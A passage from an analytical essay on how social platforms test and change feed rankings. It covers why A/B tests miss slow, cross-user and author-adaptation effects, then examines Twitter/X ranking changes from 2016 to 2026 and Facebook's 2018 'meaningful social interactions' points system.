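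The engineers didn't want to wait three months for an answer, so they added another group of users, which they picked afresh each day. These users saw the new ads for only one day, so they still had the habits of people used to the old ones. By comparing them with users who had seen the new ads all along, the engineers could watch the new habit form day by day. Users' willingness to click rose or fell along a smooth curve towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that this was good for both users and the business.

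Social platforms have seen similar delays. The results below, some of them about ten years old, are from the review by Sigerson and colleagues.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality signals from its ranking | Impressions (posts shown) rise by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity is lower after two years |
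| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time falls by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Pinterest adds badges | Daily active users rise by 7% | The gain shrinks to 2.5% |

The notification experiment ran for more than a year, and the review does not give the size of its effects. A plausible explanation is that each extra notification brings some people back today, but after many irrelevant ones people ignore all notifications or switch them off. Instagram has continued in this direction with a newer system that sends fewer notifications and gets higher engagement rates, according to Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025). This is weaker evidence than the year-long test, because dropping the least interesting notifications raises the average response even if nobody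 uses the app more.

In the second row, the signals for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show ads mattered most. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that Facebook did not need these signals.

Reversals like these are rare. In 200 experiments, Netflix compared the decision it would have made after two weeks with the one it would have made after two months, and the two matched 95% of the time. Microsoft looked for statistically significant results that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. The workshop's participants thought that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. But they also said that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content, which is the kind of change that critics of feeds worry about. Two months may also be too short to detect some reversals.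 The result of Facebook's test of quality signals had reversed by two years, but the published accounts don't say when.

A short test can also show an effect in the right direction but make it look far too small. Participants said that a ranking change can take around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches 28% of that size by the end of a two-week test and averages only 15% over the test. A change that will eventually reduce a platform's daily users by 1% would then appear to reduce them by about 0.15%.

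Running every test for longer wouldn't fully solve this. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics didn't shrink as a test went on. Counting visits for longer also wouldn't measure the quality of conversation.

### Conversations that cross between groups

A standard A/B test assumes that the version of the product one person sees doesn't affect anyone else. When it does, statisticians call this interference. Interference is almost unavoidable on social platforms, because people use them to talk to each other.

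Kufluk's *Experiments, part 2* gives the example of private messages on Twitter. If Twitter had tested them on a random sample of users, most people in the sample would have had nobody to write to. With a 5% sample, the chance that two given friends both have the feature is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The test would have failed even if everyone would have loved the feature after a full launch.

Twitter's usual solution was to test such features on whole countries. The best candidates were countries with active users who mostly talked to one another, such as Turkey and Japan, where language keeps many conversations within the country. But people in Japan use Twitter differently from people elsewhere, so a result there might not hold for other countries. Kufluk adds that an English-speaking team finds complaints in Turkish much harder to read.

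A test of a change to an existing feed can also miss the effect on authors. Suppose a new ranking makes each reader write 10% fewer replies, and the company tests it on a random 5% of users. The test will correctly show that these readers write fewer replies. But about 5% of every author's readers have the new ranking, whichever version the author has. Authors in both groups therefore lose about 0.5% of their replies, and comparing the groups shows no difference. After the launch, every author loses 10%. If authors who get fewer replies also post less, the company will see the drop in posting only after the launch. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, make the same point about LinkedIn, where they work. When the company assigns readers to versions individually, the expected difference between authors is zero, however large the true effect.

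One remedy is to put people who often interact into the same group. A cluster-randomised experiment does this by sorting users into clusters based on past interactions and assigning each whole cluster to one version. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's system, which can run this kind of test alongside an ordinary one to compare the results.

Facebook used it for two weeks on Stories, short-lived posts that friends can answer with an emoji or a text message. The new design hid most of the emoji behind a single button. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

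| Measure | Individuals assigned separately | Clusters assigned together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji replies sent | −23.6% (±0.2) | −23.8% (±0.7) |
| Emoji replies received | +0.7% (±2.4) | −6.4% (±0.9) |
| Text replies received | −0.1% (±0.3) | +2.0% (±0.6) |
| Authors who got any response | −0.2% (±0.1) | −1.2% (±0.2) |
| Authors active each day | −0.17% (±0.07) | −0.25% (±0.18) |

Viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies in both tests, so authors must have received fewer. The ordinary test showed no drop in replies received. The cluster test did, but probably underestimated it, because only about 40% of interactions took place within a cluster. The estimated loss of active authors was small and uncertain, and similar in both tests.

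Interference can also make a change look better than it is. Facebook once tested a ranking that gave more prominence to job advertisements with few applicants, and measured the number of applications to jobs that had none. Once someone with the new ranking had applied to such a job, an application to it from the comparison group, which that person might have made anyway, no longer counted. The new ranking therefore lowered the comparison group's score. The ordinary test showed a 72% increase in applications to jobs without applicants. When Facebook assigned whole commuting areas to one version or the other, the increase was 50%.

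Karrer and colleagues chose these two cases because the interference was large, and they expect that many changes at Facebook don't need a cluster test. A new font probably affects only the person reading it, but a ranking that changes who gets replies is much more likely to affect other people.

### Authors who adapt to the ranking

The job test also gave evidence that people post more when they get more responses. In the areas with the new ranking, employers were 17% more likely to post another job, though the margin of error was almost as large as the effect (±15.7 points). Su and Yan describe a similar result for ordinary posts on LinkedIn, from a 14-day cluster experiment with a ranking designed to get authors more feedback from readers. Authors who got more feedback were more likely to keep using LinkedIn and were more active, but Su and Yan don't report by how much.

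Companies can also test how a new ranking affects authors by applying it to some authors' posts instead of to some readers' feeds. This is difficult because posts from both groups of authors compete for places in the same feeds. In *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues describe a method that LinkedIn has used in recommending new connections. It tries to put each item where it would appear if all items were ranked by the version assigned to that item's author.

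Suppose one reader's feed contains posts by Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev. The old ranking puts them in that order, while the new one gives Dev, Ana, Cleo, Ben. Ben and Dev are in the treatment group, so ideally their posts would appear where the new ranking puts them, with Dev's first and Ben's fourth. Ana's and Cleo's would appear where the old ranking puts them, first and third. Ana's and Dev's posts can't both be first, so the software picks one of them at random and puts the other second. Cleo's and Ben's posts get their intended places. Across many feeds, Dev's posts get roughly the exposure they would have after a full launch, and the company can watch whether Dev posts more.

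This requires the company to score many posts with both rankings, which takes extra computing power. It also leaves out competition among authors who have all adapted. Dev may discover that provocative posts now do well, but most of Dev's rivals are still writing for the old ranking. After a launch, those rivals would also have an incentive to write provocative posts.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses an economic model to study where that competition might lead. In the model, creators choose how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but readers like quality and dislike tricks, and they ignore a post that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows each reader the post with the highest expected engagement among those the reader wouldn't ignore.

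A simplified version shows how this works. Two authors compete to be shown to one reader, which is worth 1 to the winner. Each unit of quality costs the author 1, and clickbait is free. The reader's benefit and the engagement are

benefit = 1 + quality − clickbait

engagement = quality + clickbait

and the reader accepts any post whose benefit is at least zero. An author whose post has a quality of 0.5 can add 1.5 units of clickbait before the reader refuses it, which raises engagement from 0.5 to 2. Anyone who holds back loses to a rival who doesn't, so both authors add as much clickbait as the reader will tolerate. They also vary their quality unpredictably between 0 and 1, because a rival could narrowly beat any fixed choice. The better of the two posts has an average quality of about 0.67.

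| How the platform chooses a post | Average quality | Average clickbait | Reader's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Highest quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Authors put as much effort into quality when a feed ranks by engagement as when it ranks by quality, but clickbait cancels the whole benefit to the reader. The reader would be better off with a random choice between two posts made with no effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this can also happen in their fuller model, and that once authors have adapted, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. It might therefore be a mistake even for a company that cared only about engagement.

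The best posts in the example also contain the most clickbait, because readers will put up with more of it to get something good. Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern in a Twitter dataset, although the correlation could have other causes. Less intuitively, making clickbait harder to produce can lower quality. If a unit of clickbait takes 0.2 units of effort in the example, authors still need it to compete but have less effort left for quality, and the average quality of the winning post falls from 0.67 to 0.39.

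The model assumes that readers can judge a post before opening it, which clickbait makes difficult. It also leaves out authors who write for reasons other than being seen. It therefore shows what could happen but doesn't measure how far real authors have gone in this direction. A short test on readers couldn't measure this either, because the posts in it come from authors who are still writing for the old ranking. If the test covered 5% of readers, learning to write for the new ranking would help authors only with those readers.

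### Losses too small to detect

Even an effect that appears immediately and stays within its own group can be too small to notice. Suppose each of fifty changes lowers the number of good conversations by 0.2%. The share that remains is

0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905

which is a loss of about 9.5%. Fifty launches is not many for a large platform. Sigerson and colleagues report that services with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

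A company would struggle to detect any one of these losses, because a few people do most of the talking. Suppose the company is looking for a loss of 0.2%, and the standard deviation of good conversations per person is five times the average. With a million people in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of 0.7% between the groups. The company would need about 98 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. In Facebook's Stories experiment, the cluster test's margin of error for daily active authors was 0.18 points, so a true loss of 0.2% would have been hard to distinguish from no loss.

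Small losses add up like this only if most changes push in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the number of good conversations by 0.2%, fifty changes would typically move the total by only about 1.4%. The losses might also overlap, as Twitter's gains in favorites sometimes did.

A company that selects feed changes for engagement might accept more changes that lower quality than changes that raise it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that many industry experts had found negative correlations between the quality of posts and their predicted engagement, and considered these large enough to be an important problem. Most platforms try to prevent such losses of quality by giving quality signals substantial weight in their rankings. The effect also depends on what the company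 counts. If it counts replies, fifty launches might well increase the number of replies while making the average reply less friendly.

### What better tests can repair

Companies know about all these problems and have partial remedies. For slow effects, they use proxy metrics, short-run measures that predict long-run results. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that the simplest proxy, the short-run value of the metric the company cares about, is often hard to beat. More elaborate proxies can fail once a team starts optimising for them. Suppose past experiments show that changes which make people more active after 7 days also make them more active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on the seventh day, which would raise activity that day but might not raise activity after 60. A proxy learned from notification tests may also mislead in a ranking test. A company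 can check a proxy only by running at least some experiments long enough to measure the long-run result.

Cluster designs reduce interference but don't remove it. If a fifth of each author's readers are in the wrong group, the test measures only 60% of the true effect (80% minus 20%). Su and Yan correct for this by dividing the result by 0.6. At LinkedIn, about 30% of readers were originally in the wrong group. Dropping the 85% of authors with the most mixed audiences lowered that share only to 28.7%, because their readers also read other people. Dropping a few authors at a time and reassigning their readers after each round lowered it to 17.5% and kept most of the authors.

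LinkedIn's method leaves out the accounts with the largest audiences, because their readers are too numerous and too mixed to fit into any cluster. These accounts may be among those that most influence what others post. Clusters also go out of date as people make new connections. About 85% of the links between authors and readers lasted through a 14-day experiment, and Su and Yan say that clusters may need to be redrawn during longer ones. Measuring slow effects and interference together is therefore harder than measuring either alone.

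Holdbacks are the best way to detect small losses that accumulate. Teams commonly use them to measure their progress over 6 to 12 months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes one at Facebook, a group of users who get none of the changes that the company is testing. In the example with fifty launches, a holdback of a million people would easily reveal a loss of 9.5%, which is about 13 times the gap that chance typically produces, but it wouldn't show which of the fifty changes were responsible.

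But a holdback keeps the old feed only for the people in it. Their friends have the new one and may reply to them less, and the posts they see come from authors who now write for the new ranking. If half of the 9.5% loss came from authors writing worse posts, people in the holdback would suffer that half too, and the comparison would show a loss of only about 5%. Several platforms have kept small groups of users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, but Cunningham and colleagues note that these experiments measured only the effects on readers, not on authors or friends.

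Keeping a whole country on the old version for a year would measure more of the loss, because most authors and their readers would stay on it together. But with only one or two countries to compare, the company would have trouble separating the effect of the feed change from that of an election or a rival's new app.

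## What did Twitter and X change, and what followed?

When Twitter began ranking tweets in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the old chronological feed for years. The group included nearly two million accounts active each day, so researchers could have used it to detect very small effects on conversation. Huszár and colleagues used it to measure how far ranking spread politicians' tweets, and *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* later applied a version of their measure to individual users' feeds. Both studies looked at what people saw and don't show whether their conversations got better or worse. To judge that, outsiders have had to rely mostly on the company's statements and users' descriptions of their feeds.

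### The ranked timeline of 2016

Too few of the people who signed up for Twitter kept coming back. In December 2012 it had 200 million monthly active users, and its chief executive, Dick Costolo, predicted 400 million within a year. According to Slate's *Twitter’s New Order* (2017), it had only 218 million when it filed to go public in late 2013. The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines* (2016) reported that Twitter had 320 million by early 2016 and had stopped growing. People who opened the app after a few hours away found dozens of unrelated conversations already under way, many full of in-jokes, and had to scroll a long way to find anything good.

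On 10 February 2016 Twitter introduced a feature that scored recent tweets from the accounts a user followed and put a handful of them at the top of the feed, with the rest below in the usual order. The score depended on how much engagement a tweet had received, whether that amount was unusual for its author, how often the user engaged with the author, and how long the user spent reading the author's tweets without reacting. Users had to switch the feature on at first, but the next month Twitter made it the default and let them switch it off.

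News of the plan had leaked the week before, and regular users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. According to MPR News' *Twitter tries a new kind of timeline*, they already suspected Twitter of turning into Facebook, partly because it had just replaced its stars with hearts.

Twitter's ranked feed was milder than its critics had feared. Ranked tweets appeared only when the user had been away for an hour or two, and refreshing the feed pushed them out of view. A separate box, "In case you missed it", usually appeared after several hours or days away. People who checked Twitter every ten minutes therefore noticed almost no change, while those who checked once a day got a new selection each time. The Christian Science Monitor noted that a short selection might bring infrequent visitors back more often.

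Twitter said the feature also made people more active. Mike Jahr, an engineering manager, wrote at the launch that people who used it tended to tweet and retweet more. He didn't describe the comparison, and if these people had chosen to use the feature, they may have been keener users already. A year later Deepak Rao, the product manager for the timeline, told Slate that "every possible engagement and attention metric went up". People even wrote more tweets, which surprised Twitter's product managers. The company refused to say how large the increases were. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, credited modest gains in users and engagement in late 2016 to "better relevance in both the timeline and notifications", but revenue was flat.

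Rao's team ran dozens of experiments a month, so the claims probably rest on proper comparisons. There is decent evidence that ranking raised usage, and strong evidence that Twitter adopted it for that purpose. The size of the effect is unknown, and Dorsey's remark doesn't separate the timeline's effect from that of the notifications.

Fewer than 2% of users opted out. This seems to support Bret Taylor, Facebook's former chief technology officer, who had written before the launch that people always say they don't want an algorithmic feed but their behaviour shows that they do. But Rao said that the ranked tweets were easy to miss by design, and people rarely switch off something they haven't noticed. The figure also doesn't separate heavy tweeters, who write most of the tweets, from other users. Twitter's research in 2022 found that heavy tweeters made up just under a tenth of monthly users.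 If the share was similar in 2016 and everyone who opted out was a heavy tweeter, about a fifth of heavy tweeters would have rejected the feature.

Ranking could have either helped or harmed conversation. It can break up an exchange, because an hour-old tweet at the top of the feed attracts answers after everyone else has moved on, and a reply can appear above the remark that prompted it. A count of tweets and retweets wouldn't show this damage, and might even rise because of it. But the new timeline also showed people more tweets from the accounts they interacted with most, which should have helped friends keep talking. Slate found the service "a little friendlier and livelier", and also found that the most popular tweets spread much further than before.

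Critics at the time worried more about filtering. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had argued in 2014 that Twitter was rewarding because people, not software, chose what to pass on. In her Facebook feed that year, Ice Bucket Challenge videos had at first crowded out the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. In 2017, Slate's writer made a point of following and reading several conservatives on Twitter but rarely liked their tweets, and the ranked selection almost never included those tweets. Twitter ran surveys to correct for this, and Rao's team distinguished "salad", such as a commuter railway's service updates, from "doughnuts", tweets that flatter a reader's existing views.

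### Strangers in the feed, and a fight over tabs

The 2016 version of the ranked feed only reordered tweets from accounts the user followed. By 2017 Twitter was experimenting with occasional tweets from other accounts, and in 2023 it said that about half of the ranked feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. This gradual change was much bigger for conversation than the 2016 reordering that caused #RIPTwitter.

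Users objected when Twitter opened on the ranked feed by default. In March 2022 its iPhone app put the ranked and chronological feeds in two tabs and always opened on the ranked one. People who had set the app to chronological order complained, and Twitter withdrew the tabs within days. In January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, the tabs returned under the names "For You" and "Following", and the app again opened on the ranked feed. Later that month, after more complaints, Twitter let its website reopen on whichever tab the user had last read. These reversals don't show how ranking by default affected usage.

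X has since made the chronological feed harder to reach again. By 2026 the Following tab had its own ranked order, called "Popular", and users who wanted the newest posts first had to select "Recent". *The For You page is killing Social* (murmurationstwo) describes installing a browser extension because every new session opened on For You. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) describes giving up on the tabs and reading X entirely through lists of chosen accounts. Both writers are heavy users who know exactly what they want, and someone who visits twice a month is unlikely to install anything.

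The company also changed how it talked about success. In January 2024, Robison reported in *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter* that X had a new engagement metric, user seconds. It measures total time, so it favours heavy users. Musk also kept quoting monthly users, so it is hard to tell from outside which metric mattered more when the two conflicted.

### The ranking system of 2026

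X rebuilt its ranking in late 2025 and published the code on 19 January 2026. The old system had many separately built parts. One, SimClusters, grouped accounts into communities with shared interests, and others used what a user's friends had engaged with. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026), the new system replaced the hand-written rules with a transformer based on xAI's Grok model. X wrote, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system" (quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*).

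Removing a hand-written rule that favours posts liked by a user's friends could easily weaken friendships without anyone intending it. The rule boosts those posts regardless of what the model has learned. Without it, friendship affects the feed only if the model picks it up from records of behaviour. Someone who enjoys a friend's posts but seldom reacts to them, and who often argues with strangers, leaves a record mostly about the strangers.

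Swipe Insight's *X Releases Core Algorithm Code* reports that new users were spending more time on X under the new system, while overall usage was declining amid competition from Meta's Threads. Musk said the algorithm "sucks". If Vendrov's argument about the marginal user is right, we would expect new users to spend more time on X and regular users to complain more. But X also rebuilt its process for welcoming new users around this time, which may have increased their time on X regardless of the feed.

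Regular users complained that the feed was unstable. One user quoted by thezvi liked a single picture of a penguin and then found that penguins made up about 80% of the feed. The published code couldn't settle such complaints, so a few people started counting for themselves. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, media researchers say the release is not very meaningful because the data behind the model are unknown.

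In February, Jonathan Stray, who studies recommendation systems, had an AI model count how many posts in his For You feed came from accounts he followed. He persuaded two other people to do the same. thezvi ran a similar count in April and repeated it in July.

| Month (2026) | Whose feed | Share from followed accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Stray | 16% |
| February | Two others | 5% and 11% |
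| April | thezvi | 27% |
| July | thezvi | 37% |

All of these figures are below the roughly 50% that Twitter claimed in 2023. The February and April figures come from different people, so I wouldn't read the table as a steady recovery from 5% to 37%. thezvi is careful about which posts to engage with, which probably raises the share. The number of accounts a person follows must matter too, since following 4,000 people gives the system far more posts by followed accounts to choose from than following 300.

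The rise from April to July is better evidence because it was measured in one person's feed. The July count covered 300 posts, so chance alone would typically move the result by less than six percentage points either way. Something probably changed in that feed. It is unclear whether the average feed changed in the same way, but X could find out quickly.

### Silver's chart

In April 2026 the statistician Nate Silver published a chart of the accounts with the most engagement on X. He had seen a similar chart for February, found it depressing, tracked down the data and made his own with help from Claude, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Elon Musk’s X Is a Freak Show* (2026). His chart covered the first three months of the year, according to Barrett Media's *Fox News, Candace Owens, Dan Bongino, Scott Jennings, Clay Travis Dot List* (2026). Protos' *Nate Silver says X is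 rigged* reports that Musk came first with 251 million engagements and Eric Daugherty, a right-leaning influencer, had 109 million, while the New York Times, with 53 million followers, was barely visible. Silver complained that the top accounts were very right-leaning and, just as importantly, of "incredibly low quality".

Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, replied that the data were inaccurate and missing half the network. Silver answered that the data came from an analytics company, Cluvio, and that X was welcome to publish better data.

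If the chart missed half of every account's engagement, correcting it would double each total and leave the order unchanged. The chart would be misleading only if a larger share was missing for some accounts than for others, for instance if Cluvio tracked political influencers more closely than musicians or footballers. Bier didn't say which half was missing. Pirate Wires' *Thank You, Garbage Dump*, a reply to Silver, calls the chart "apparently incorrect" but agrees that the most popular accounts are of very low quality.

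In the argument that followed, Silver pointed to a New York Times post about Iran that had collected 94 likes in 45 minutes, or about one for every 560,000 followers. Bier said that the article was behind a paywall, and that a post from which only 0.1% of users could get any value would naturally rank lower. This is an unusually candid statement of how ranking by average engagement treats minorities. A post that a few thousand subscribers would value highly loses to one that millions find mildly diverting, unless the model is good at telling the subscribers apart. (Economist Alan Cole replied that even people who can't open the article benefit from a link that backs up a claim.)

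The chart shows who receives engagement, not what people say to each other, and this limits it as evidence about interaction quality more than its missing data does. There is also no earlier chart to compare it with, so it can't show that the 2026 ranking made anything worse. People leaving the site after 2022 could have produced much the same picture. According to thezvi, Silver himself traces the worst of the damage to the ranked feed of March 2016, long before Musk bought the company. I think this is hard to reconcile with how little the 2016 version changed at first, though it did make the later versions possible.

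The quarrel produced some evidence about who writes the hostile replies. Bier said that when he joined X, he had its threat team investigate replies that people blamed on foreign bots. He said the most "deranged & divisive" ones generally came from home internet connections in the United States, with no sign that the writers were disguising their location. The team found little foreign interference in American policy debates, apart from people in developing countries trying to earn money from X's payments to authors. X hasn't released the data. If the findings are right, most of the hostile replies come from real people, and removing bots won't get rid of them. The ranking can still affect how often those replies appear in other people's conversations.

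X has tried to change authors' incentives through those payments. Bier announced that accounts which mostly repost other people's material would have their payments cut to 60%, with a further deduction to follow. He said that a hundred stolen posts a day, along with clickbait, had crowded out "real creators" and hurt the growth of new authors. He promised that X would not reduce anyone's reach for posting such material. The change therefore reduces what authors earn from bait but not the attention they get from it.

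thezvi belongs to neither group but has felt the same pull. The blogger has gone viral a few times and says that it always took a post that was at least slightly toxic, or that left room for people to object. Long, careful posts rarely attract replies. That is one author's experience, but it fits a formula in which a predicted reply counts for much more than a predicted like.

### From Karpathy's complaint to the mutuals boost

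In June 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that X felt more aggressive and more like Reddit than ever before, and that the algorithm encouraged this. Musk replied, "We need a complete overhaul of the algorithm." Karpathy later deleted his post, so this account of it relies on the paraphrase in Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

Bier replied that the old system had a clear source of recommendations in the posts that a user's friends had liked. The new model could infer some of these, but X now showed less from friends of friends overall. He said that strong content brings people in and emotional connection keeps them, and that X needed to show posts that preserve long-term relationships between users rather than optimise only for consumption.

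This is close to what Ma's model of loyal users implies, and it means Bier's argument for friends is about growth. Bier gave no numbers, so his remarks are good evidence of what the person in charge of the product believed, but weaker evidence that he was right.

Meanwhile, in April, X had closed Communities, a feature where people with a shared interest could talk in smaller groups. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes Bier's explanation that fewer than 0.4% of users used it, that it produced 80% of reports of spam, financial scams and malware, and that it took up the team's time "while the rest of the app suffered". Of 550 million monthly users, 0.4% is 2.2 million people, which would be a large forum anywhere else. The spam figure is a serious reason to close Communities, but a team that judges features by the share of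 users they reach will always find it easy to close one like this.

On 13 July Bier announced that X was rolling out a "small tweak" to show people's posts to more of their mutuals (quoted in full in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). He said the team had noticed that data about who follows whom back was "missing from the algo", so friends appeared less often in a user's replies. The reply section, he said, had come to feel "like a battleground with people you don't recognize". Bier also hoped the change would help groups form around shared interests.

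The fix works indirectly, by showing a user's post to more friends. Some of them answer, so the replies contain more familiar names. By August the reply weight for mutuals was 20 instead of 5, a large difference for anyone with hundreds of mutuals. If a viewer has a 1% chance of replying to a friend's post, the higher weight adds 0.15 to the post's score. The viewer's chance of liking the post would have to rise by 30 percentage points to add as much.

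Users noticed the change immediately. Romy, a user thezvi quotes, said that 90% of her feed was suddenly people she followed, and compared it to walking into a party where she knew everyone. She likened the earlier feed to a boardwalk she once visited, where a man ate glass for tips. Others soon complained that they saw too little from people they didn't know. A user called Daniel, who follows over 4,000 accounts, saw only mutuals and wondered what was happening on the rest of the site, and another asked for 90% friends and 10% something else. thezvi, who follows about 300 accounts, found that 37% of the feed came from followed accounts and thought it was vastly improved.

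Bier, X's head of product, said that the ranking lacked data about mutuals and that friends appeared less in replies as a result. He was in a position to know, and the admission reflected poorly on the company, so I'd treat this as a documented cause. X could plausibly have lost the data when it removed the old system's hand-built features, but this is undocumented. Many people, including Bier, had the impression that replies became more hostile. However, "people you don't recognize" can be polite, and no published measurement compares the tone of replies on X before and after either change.

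The motive is even less clear. Bier described an omission, not a decision to show fewer friends because it raised usage. A short A/B test could miss an omission of this kind, because authors in both groups would lose replies. But without X's test results, this explanation is a guess.

The same difficulty applies to the boost. Bier cited no test or usage figure when he announced it, and an ordinary test on a sample of viewers would not have shown authors getting more replies. The enthusiastic posts from July don't replace a test, because they come from people who write a lot and have many mutuals, and so had the most to gain. Someone who follows forty accounts, few of which follow back, would have noticed very little and wouldn't have posted about it.

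X also considered letting people set their own mix. In June Bier showed a prototype in which a user types a request to Grok and then adjusts sliders for topics such as science or sports. He doubted that people can express what they want through such controls, and asked whether someone who opts out of news should still hear about an earthquake. X already offers custom timelines and a button that hides a topic for a day, which Bier said help "power users". Topic controls don't do much about the problem he had just described, because a slider for science doesn't bring back a friend's posts about other subjects.

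### Did X grow?

Bier resigned as head of product in August 2026 after just over a year, and stayed on as an adviser. In his farewell he wrote that X had seen "unprecedented growth in new users & engagement", broken records every month and climbed 70 places in the App Store. Social Media Today (2026) compared claims like these with what the company had reported in official documents.

| Claim | Official or fuller figure |
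| --- | --- |
| 600 million monthly active users (Musk, May 2024, and often repeated) | 520 million in December 2025 and 550 million in March 2026 |
| Record-high usage (Musk, early 2026) | Usage in the European Union fell by 15% in the second half of 2025 |
| Record average time per day (Bier, January 2026) | The chart covered only iPhones verified through a phone number on a major carrier |

The monthly totals come from the prospectus of SpaceX, which now owns X. They show growth of nearly 6% in three months. They also suggest that either the 600 million figure was never right or X lost users after 2024 and then won some back. The European figure and Musk's claim could both be true, since Europe is only part of X's audience and the two cover different months. Bier's chart could also be accurate. Counting only verified iPhones on major carriers is a reasonable way to exclude bots, but it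 also excludes everyone with an Android phone, and the iPhone owners it counts may be unusually committed users.

The 550 million figure may include people who use only the chatbot, because SpaceX (2026) gives it for the company's "integrated AI platforms across Grok and X". In the same sentence, the company reports 1.3 billion accounts active at some point in the previous twelve months. If the two numbers are comparable, more than half of the accounts active during the year were inactive in a typical month. Some of those accounts are surely duplicates and bots, but the large number of occasional users helps explain why a company might design for them.

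The prospectus gives 350 million posts a day. In 2023, according to Social Media Today, X reported 500 million, made up of 100 million original posts, 100 million replies and 300 million quotes and reposts. The new figure is 30% lower, but it doesn't show whether people talk less, because it comes with no breakdown. In particular, it lacks the number of replies per day, which would be the most useful figure here. If the new total leaves out plain reposts, original posts and replies may well have increased.

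There is weaker evidence that X's 2026 changes increased usage than that Twitter's 2016 changes did. A year after the 2016 launch, Twitter's product manager said that ranking had raised every metric, and the company's results were at least consistent with modest gains. In 2026, X's executives announced records while the official figures moved in both directions, and nobody outside the company can attribute any of the movement to a particular change in the feed. X grew between December and March, when the new ranking was in place and friends were, by Bier's account, underrepresented in the feed, but so much else changed at X in those months that the growth doesn't show that underrepresenting friends helped.

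### After the boost

X has kept changing the ranking since Bier left. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes new models that better predict how long a person will look at a post and whether they will finish reading it, but says the effect on feeds is uncertain.

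This could help or hurt conversation. Long posts that people read to the end and don't argue with would do better, as thezvi has been asking. With the August weight of 0.004 per second, a predicted minute of reading adds 0.24 to a post's score, as much as a 4.8% chance of a reply from someone who isn't a mutual. More accurate predictions would help the posts that do hold people's attention. But reading time measures consumption, and Bier had warned in June against optimising only for that. A friend's two-line joke would gain little from this weight because it takes three seconds to read.

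Other changes since then have favoured exchanges between people over posts that just attract replies. X added its labels for reply-fishing posts on 19 November, according to Mick, and by early December the system had begun checking them while building a feed. X's automatic spam labelling used to treat a quick back-and-forth as possible spam, but it now skips a user's answer to someone who has replied to them. The mutuals boost was still in place, with the same 20 points for a predicted reply.

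Mick also found a penalty that X has built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post gets more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity". X seems to assume that people repost what angers them and like what pleases them, though plenty of useful news must get reposted at that rate too.

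## What did Facebook and Instagram change, and what followed?

X now gives extra weight to replies between people who follow each other. Facebook tried something similar in January 2018, when it rebuilt its main feed, the News Feed, to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know far more about this change than about any of X's, because the Wall Street Journal later obtained internal memos about it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Facebook got people to interact more, but its own researchers soon warned that the platform was becoming an angrier place.

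### Thirty points for a comment

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Posts in which people wrote about their own lives had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. The company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Teams studied the problem but, a data scientist wrote in 2020, "never really figured out why metrics declined". Their best guess was that video and other professional material was partly to blame. Another employee, whose May 2018 presentation Gizmodo later published, argued that ranked feeds discourage personal sharing even as they raise usage.

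In December 2017 Facebook decided to give points to each kind of interaction and arrange the feed to produce as many points as possible.

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

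In the earlier invented example, a user had a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a provocative opinion about cyclists, both chances were 4%. Before any multiplier, the photo scores 0.20 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.35 under Facebook's points system, and the opinion scores 0.04 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.24. If the opinion came from a stranger, the photo would rank higher only if points between friends counted for more than three and a half times as much as points between strangers.

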